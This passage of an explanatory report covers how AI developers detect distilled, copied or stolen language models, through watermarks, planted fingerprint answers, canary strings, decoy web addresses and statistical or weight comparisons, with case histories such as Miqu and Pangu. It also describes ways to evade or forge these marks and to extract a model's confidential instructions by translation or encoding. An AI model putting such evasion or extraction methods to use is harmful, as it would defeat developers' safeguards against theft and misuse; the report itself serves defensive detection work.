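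The test's results also depended on the subject of the questions. The students had learned maths from marked text, and the test found almost nothing when the researchers asked them about code or chatted with them. A developer therefore needs to guess which skill a rival copied, and may be able to use its traffic logs to decide where to start.

### Washing the mark out

A distiller can try to remove the watermark before or after training. Pan and colleagues found that running the training text through an ordinary paraphrasing program weakened strong watermarks but did not always remove them. A second method worked better: they worked out which words the watermark favoured and steered the trained student away from them as it wrote. This left too little evidence to convince anyone, and the student did about as well on tests as one that kept the watermark. Pan did the work during an internship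 at Zhipu, which Anthropic later accused of distillation, so developers should assume that large distillers know about these methods.

Further training can hide a mark even if the distiller isn't trying to. When Sander and colleagues trained a marked student again on human-written text, the evidence weakened from odds of about 1 in 10¹⁵ to about 1 in 10⁸, which is still very strong, but they had access to the student's weights. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, further training on unmarked reasoning text reduced detection from 100% of students to 1%, the same as the false alarm rate, and raised the students' maths scores by 4.8 points. With the weights and the original training texts, testers could still detect 82% of the students. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers, left the mark intact.

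Text watermarks don't work on some kinds of distillation. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and a grade such as 7 out of 10 has no word choices to mark. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a way to pass on a mark through the scores. Student models trained on the scores picked up recognisable habits in how they solved problems and presented answers. The marks were still detectable after further training, but deliberate attempts to remove them weakened them more than further training did.

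A thief who steals the weights can also escape a watermark like Claude's. Software applies it while choosing among the model's suggested words, so someone who runs the model on other software can leave it out. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark built into the weights of models that send each word through a few of their many specialised parts, called experts. In one test, a thief used the stolen model to train a student model of a different design. The detector flagged 79% to 81% of the student's texts, compared with about 1.4% of texts from students of an unmarked model, which gives each flagged text a likelihood ratio of nearly 60.

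### Secret questions and answers

Developers can also recognise stolen weights by training the model to give unusual answers to a few secret questions. For example, a model might answer "marmalade" when someone asks what goes best with a rainy Tuesday in March. If an unknown model gives many of these planted answers, which researchers call fingerprints, it is probably a copy. A distilled model usually won't learn them, because the distiller would have to ask the secret questions.

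The answers have to be unusual enough to identify the model, but very strange ones can make it worse at other tasks. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, ranked the possible answers by probability, set aside the likeliest ones that together made up 80%, and picked at random from the next three. Another model therefore has at most a 1 in 3 chance of giving the chosen answer. If the developer asks M questions and gets at least m planted answers, the probability of a false match is at most:

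exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/3)²)

With 30 questions, an innocent model should match no more than about 10 of the chosen answers. If the suspect matches 23, the chance that an innocent model would match that many is at most about 1 in 78,000 by the formula. The true chance is probably much smaller, because the original model gave the chosen answers only 1.4% of the time before the training.

The researchers planted 1,024 fingerprints in a Llama model, using safeguards during training to protect its general performance, and then trained it further on an ordinary set of instructions. The model still gave 77% of the planted answers. When they planted 8,192 fingerprints, over 60% remained. An older method, which paired normal questions with random answers, kept 9% of 1,024 fingerprints with the same safeguards. Without them, the new method kept 97%, but the model did slightly worse on general tests. *Prompt2Fingerprint*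 (2026) also reports that most models kept their fingerprints after further training on two datasets.

A developer can use fingerprints as a canary trap by planting different questions in the copy of the model it gives each hosting company, so that it can tell whose copy leaked. Mistral, a French developer, said that one of its models, which leaked in 2024 under the name Miqu, carried a watermark. Thieves with several copies could compare the answers and suppress any that differ. To prevent this, Nasery and colleagues planted each fingerprint in a random set of copies, so that any small group of copies would still share some. In simulations with 2,048 copies, the method almost always identified at least one of three thieves working together, as long as each copy had about 500 fingerprints.

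These rates mostly show how often fingerprints survive when nobody is trying hard to remove them. A thief who runs the model also controls which questions reach it and which answers leave. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting methods while leaving the models useful. Each test also uses up fingerprints, because a thief who sees the questions can block them from then on. At 30 questions a test, 1,024 fingerprints would last for 34 tests.

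### Innocent and forged marks

A probability of 1 in 8 billion in a watermark test is the chance that a model trained on no marked text would score so high, not the chance that the company is innocent. People post Claude's answers on websites, where other developers collect text to train their models. Blopig points out that such a model could carry a faint version of Claude's mark, and calls the size of the effect an open question. A company might also have trained on a public collection of Claude's answers without using Claude.

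Tests that detect fainter marks catch more distillers, but they also flag more developers that merely scraped marked text from the web. A test that fails to detect marks even when 10% of the training text carries them will rarely flag such a developer, whereas one that works at 1% might. Where the marks appear can help distinguish the two groups. If a rival's model shows a strong mark in one narrow skill, and suspicious accounts had been collecting answers about that skill, scraping is an unlikely explanation.

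A developer could get better evidence by using a separate watermark key for accounts it suspects. Few of those accounts' answers should reach the public web, so finding that key's watermark in a rival's model would link the model to the accounts. Anthropic says its watermark carries no information about the user or organisation, so the company does not appear to use separate keys in this way.

Attackers can also forge a watermark. *DITTO* (2025) describes an attack that trains a student model on watermarked answers, isolates the word preferences the student inherits, and adds them to another model's output. The text then appears to come from the company that owns the watermark. An attacker could use this to blame Claude for text it never wrote, or put the forged text where a rival is likely to collect it for training. A secret key offers limited protection, because an attacker can imitate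 the pattern without knowing the key.

### Decoys that a jailbreak would reach

Watermarks and fingerprints do not reveal jailbreaks. A jailbroken model's answer carries the same watermark as any other, and fingerprints identify the model whether or not anyone has jailbroken it. To detect a jailbreak, the developer has to plant something that only a successful attacker would reach.

For example, a developer could put a canary string in the confidential instructions that the model receives before each conversation, then use software to search the model's answers for it. If the string appears, somebody has made the model reveal the instructions. An attacker could evade an exact search by asking the model to translate or encode the instructions.

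For a more dangerous kind of request, the developer could train the model to include a fictitious web address in any answer it gives, and then watch for visits to that address. A visit would suggest that someone had got the answer and was acting on it, though the visitor might be a researcher or a program following links from a public post. An attacker who uses a jailbreak for another purpose would never see the address, so the decoy covers only the kinds of misuse the developer expected.

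## Recognising a copied or leaked model from the outside

Watermarks and secret questions help only if the developer planted them before the copying. A developer who planted nothing, and whose logs don't cover the copying, has to look for evidence in the suspect model itself. Anyone can send questions to a model that a company offers as a service. If the company has also published the weights, researchers can compare them directly with the original model's weights.

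### Models that name the wrong maker

The quickest test is to ask the model who made it. When users asked Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, its answer suggested that OpenAI had developed it, and it sent people who wanted technical details to an OpenAI page. iFlytek denied copying and blamed similar training data. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe the case in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. They tested 27 models for this identity confusion and found it in about a quarter.

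The models that misidentified themselves otherwise answered very differently from the models they named, so the researchers attributed the errors to hallucination rather than copying. These differences are good evidence that nobody had simply renamed another company's model, but weaker evidence against distillation, because a student model can learn its teacher's name from a few answers and still write differently.

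*Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong maker, and that four of these named Anthropic. If half of all models distilled from Claude would name Anthropic, compared with about 10% of other models (the rate among the 41), the likelihood ratio is about 5. Naming Anthropic would then raise a 5% suspicion that a model was distilled from Claude to about 21%. If some of the four had trained on Claude's answers, the rate among other models would be lower and the ratio higher.

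Attacking AI agents are even less reliable at naming their own model. In *Say Shibboleth*, honeypots asked agents for a model name, and 7,854 of 16,925 replies were wrong. A correct name is also weak evidence, as with Kriminal's claim to be Grok.

### Shared habits and errors

Models also have habits that their makers may not think to change. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a test that uses requests such as "Name a color" and "Name a fruit". Forty one-word answers identified the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials, compared with about 1% for guessing. The test assumes that the suspect model is one of the 94, so it suits a developer who thinks a service is running its model unaltered. It would work less well on a new model that had only learned from the developer's model.

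OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use characters outside the basic English set more often than other models do. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that models trained on o1's answers pick up this tendency. They replaced those characters in o1's answers with codes and measured how much less probable the answers became under each model. The effect was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four models trained on o1's answers, and at most 0.037 for nine models that had probably never learned from o1. Three of the nine still showed a statistically significant effect, and the researchers treat the tendency as a clue rather than proof.

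A shared skill can be much stronger evidence of copying if nobody else could have learned it. On 29 May 2024, a team with two Stanford students released Llama 3-V, a model that could interpret images. Four days later, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub pointed out that it had the same structure and configuration file as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, according to a timeline from Caixin Global (2024). Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest had released that model earlier in May.

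A matching structure is modest evidence of copying, because anyone may build on a published design. But Llama 3-V could also read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts. Tsinghua's Liu Zhiyuan said that his team had scanned and annotated the slips itself and had never published the data. Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* reports that Liu also said the two models made the same mistakes. The skill worked like an unintended canary string, because the Stanford team could have acquired it from MiniCPM's weights or answers, but not from the web.

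The students' admission settled the matter. Two of them apologised on 3 June, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). MiniCPM was already public, so their offence was using it without credit rather than stealing a secret.

### Comparing answers statistically

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that customers can use to check whether a service runs the model it advertises. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that two services' answers come from the same distribution. The tester sends 25 prompts to both services and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. Software then computes the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure Liu and colleagues used to compare windows of traffic.

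With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked versions of a model. It always detected the substitution of an unrelated model, but it detected some swaps between close relatives in Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in 2024, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

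A developer looking for copies can easily misread this test. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that the two services are not identical, and a thief can make them differ by giving the stolen model a little extra training. In one experiment, the test detected the change more than half the time after the model was trained once on 1,000 examples. Passing the test doesn't prove that two models are the same either, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) notes about its own use of the test on resold access to leading models.

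Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, ask a more useful question for finding altered copies, which is whether the suspect resembles its supposed parent more than it resembles other models. They send thousands of random prompts to the suspect, the parent and a set of control models, and record only the first word, or part of a word, of each answer. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the parent no more often than with that control. The test compares the two rates of agreement:

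z = (agreement with parent − agreement with control) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

Here p is the average of the two rates and T is the number of prompts. Suppose the suspect agrees with the parent on 40% of 3,000 prompts and the most similar control agrees with it on 35%. The difference is 0.05 and the denominator is 0.0125, so z is 4, and chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 30,000 tests. The suspect's agreement rate has to exceed every control's, and the researchers tighten the threshold to allow for the number of comparisons.

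In tests on two collections totalling more than 600 small public models, with 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the method's positive results were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. But in the larger collection, 383 of the 531 models were derived from another. If derived models were rarer, a larger share of the positive results would be wrong.

Sending more prompts found more of the copies but made the accusations less accurate, because a large sample can confirm even faint resemblances, which often come from similar training data rather than copying. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of accusations in the more varied collection were right. A medical model will resemble any other medical model more than a general chatbot, so the controls have to include models with the same speciality.

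These results also assume that nobody is trying to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that queries the suspect model in a similar way, assumes the same.

### Finding a distilled model's teacher

A distilled model may resemble its teacher only slightly, because most of its behaviour comes from its earlier training. Rawat and colleagues therefore look at how the suspect has changed since an earlier version. They collect answers from several possible teachers and calculate how surprising each answer is to the old and new versions:

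score = average surprise to the earlier version − average surprise to the suspect

Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives each token. Suppose the suspect model's surprise at Claude's answers falls from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions, while its surprise at another model's answers falls from 1.1 to 1.0. The suspect has moved further towards Claude, which scores 0.3, than towards the other model, which scores 0.1. The null hypothesis is that the leading candidate's margin, here 0.2, is no larger than a threshold chosen from models with known teachers. The researchers name a teacher only if the result is significant on two separate sets of about 200 prompts.

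In a trial on seven public models openly trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, the method detected six, and it named no other model as the teacher when the researchers removed R1 from the list of candidates. In controlled experiments, it detected 13 of 19 student models with no false positives. But when the researchers chose the threshold without any examples from the teacher in question and then left that teacher off the list, the method named the wrong teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

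The method needs the suspect's probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal, a suitable earlier version, and the teacher's reasoning traces. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, they failed to identify it as the teacher of any of the seven models. This is a serious obstacle for outside auditors, because the leading American companies hide their models' reasoning. A developer has its own model's traces, so it should be able to run the test on a rival's model if the weights are published.

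The researchers also applied the method to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025. The leading candidate for its teacher, by a wide margin, was R1, which DeepSeek had released in January, after QwQ's preview version. They call this result preliminary, partly because the possible teachers may have learned from one another.

### Comparing weights

Comparing weights gives the clearest evidence of copying. A language model contains many layers, each with thousands of units that do small parts of the calculation. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Two models that started from different random numbers have units in unrelated orders, but a copy usually keeps the original's order even after further training.

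*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was copied from another. The test pairs each unit in one model with its best match in the other and checks whether the two hold the same position. If a layer had only ten units, unrelated models would line up perfectly about once in 3.6 million tries. Real layers are far larger, so a perfect match by chance is even less likely, and the test combines the results from all layers.

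The null hypothesis is that the two models began from independent random weights. The researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 models and identified all 69 related pairs. For each of these, the probability of so extreme a result under the null hypothesis was too small for the computer to store. One of the copies had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the original.

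A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the units. A second test therefore matches the units twice, using two sets of weights that have to be shuffled together. If both matchings reveal the same shuffle, the models are related. This test has no mathematically guaranteed false alarm rate, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance. It still recognised copies after any one layer had been retrained from scratch.

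The method also helped confirm the origins of Miqu, which appeared on the forum 4chan in early 2024. Its first users noticed that it performed about as well as Mistral's best models, and suspected a leak. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", as VentureBeat reported. Mensch said the leaked copy carried a watermark, but he did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer. According to The Decoder, he also said Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2.

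Zhu and colleagues later found an overwhelming match between Miqu and Llama 2, while two other models of the same size showed none. That agrees with Mensch's account, but many companies had built on Llama 2. Researchers would have needed Mistral's own copy to connect Miqu with Mistral from weights alone, so it was Mensch's admission that confirmed the connection.

### The dispute over Pangu

Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes the first sign, a comparison of weights.

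The researchers measured how widely the weights vary in four parts of each layer, which gives a curve for each part from the model's first layer to its last. The curves for Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match. Most pairs among the 12 models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers suspected that Huawei had converted Qwen into Pangu, and they showed that the curves stayed similar in a model that Alibaba was known to have converted from an older one.

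zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, reported that the accusers had also found a 2024 copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's code. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day. It said that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab acknowledged drawing on open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* explains. That would account for the notice, since a company can reuse a rival's code without its weights.

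The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Unlike Zhu's test, HonestAGI's has no known false alarm rate, and two curves that both rise steadily with depth will correlate strongly whatever their origins. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), a study of tests for tracing models' origins, found that a method labelled PDF, apparently HonestAGI's "parameter distribution fingerprinting", gave high scores even to independently trained models. Two other weight tests gave those models scores near zero.

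HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, which is little evidence either way, and nothing public has settled the dispute. Both companies published their weights, so researchers could make progress by running Zhu's second test. A clear match would show that Huawei had given a false account of how it made the model, but it would not show theft, since anyone could download Qwen.

### One resemblance, several causes

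| Explanation | Similarity of answers | Do the weights match? | What else would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or leaked weights | Usually strong | Yes | Access records, no licence |
| Licensed or open reuse | Usually strong | Yes | A licence or public release |
| Distillation | Strongest in the copied skills | No | A shift since the last version, the provider's logs |
| Shared training data | Varies | No | The same habits in other models trained on that data |
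| AI text on the web | Usually weak | No | Similar habits in other models of the same age |

Comparing weights separates the first two explanations from the other three. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training two models on the same data from different random starts, and their tests found no match. By their definition, a distilled model is also independent of its teacher.

No test of the weights can show whether the new owner had permission to use them. The makers of SOLAR-10.7B, for example, started with the published weights of Mistral-7B and extended the model from 32 layers to 48. *FNF* (2026) uses SOLAR to test whether its method can recognise reused weights in a model of a different shape. A thief who stole private weights and added layers to disguise them could produce the same match, so investigators can tell the two cases apart only by checking licences and records.

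A model can also have more than one source. DeepSeek made some of its smaller models by training published Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. A weight comparison would correctly connect such a model to Alibaba or Meta, and Rawat's method correctly connects it to DeepSeek.

Distillation is harder to distinguish from shared data or AI text on the web, because all three can affect a model's answers without leaving a match in the weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) found that more closely related models were more similar, in a group that included models with the same training data but different weights. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by comparing the suspect with other models of about the same age. If they all picked up some of Claude's phrases from the web, those phrases are not evidence against any one of them. A sudden shift towards Claude in a single skill would be harder to explain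 that way.

### Weights that never reappear

In February 2023, Meta began offering its LLaMA model to researchers it approved individually. On 3 March, about a week after applications opened, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link was the first public sign of the leak. Anyone with an approved copy could compare the files, so nobody needed a statistical test to identify the model.

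LLaMA and Miqu were easy to recognise because whoever leaked them wanted other people to have them. If a spy agency or criminal group runs stolen weights in private, the developer has no suspect model to query or examine. It might see the results, such as more capable cyberattacks, but attackers could also carry those out with a public model or a jailbreak.

Developers therefore have to look for the theft itself. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Suppose its servers normally send out 2 million answers a day at 5 kilobytes each, or 10 gigabytes in total. A thief who added 10 gigabytes a day would double the traffic and need 50 days to copy the file. If staff had a 10% chance of noticing on any given day, the thief would have only about a 0.5% chance of finishing unnoticed. Adding 1 gigabyte a day would be much harder to notice, but the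 copying would take 500 days, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

That calculation doesn't cover an employee who leaves with a disk or a customer who is allowed to hold a copy. For those cases, developers need records of who opened or copied the weights and when. The list of suspects is shorter if fewer people and machines have access. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, makes a similar argument. It lists 38 kinds of attack and advises developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems.

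A more recent break-in at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses, came to light through internal evidence. According to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), Fireworks noticed on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing internal credentials, and it began to warn customers the next day. It said at first that it had found no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. The report adds that on 24 October, attackers broke into the company's development machines by exploiting a security incident at a cloud provider.

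On 10 November, five weeks after the first sign, Fireworks confirmed that intruders had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete sets of model weights. The company's first statement may have been correct at the time, because the attackers returned afterwards. Fireworks hired outside forensic investigators, but its confirmation did not establish that anyone had copied a working model. The report links the break-in to a trade in stolen access to AI models, so the attackers may not have been after the weights.

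Another break-in, at Mistral in May 2026, became public when hackers threatened to leak what they had taken unless somebody bought it. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) lists source code and training data among the stolen material but does not mention weights. No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed in 2026 the theft of a complete set of its model's weights, though a developer with poor records might never discover such a theft.

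Early detection also limits the damage, because a developer can't recall a copied file the way it can cancel a stolen password. If staff stop the 50-day transfer on its fifth day, the thief has a tenth of the weights and cannot run the model. By the time a working copy turns up elsewhere, the thief has had the full weights for some time and may have passed them on.
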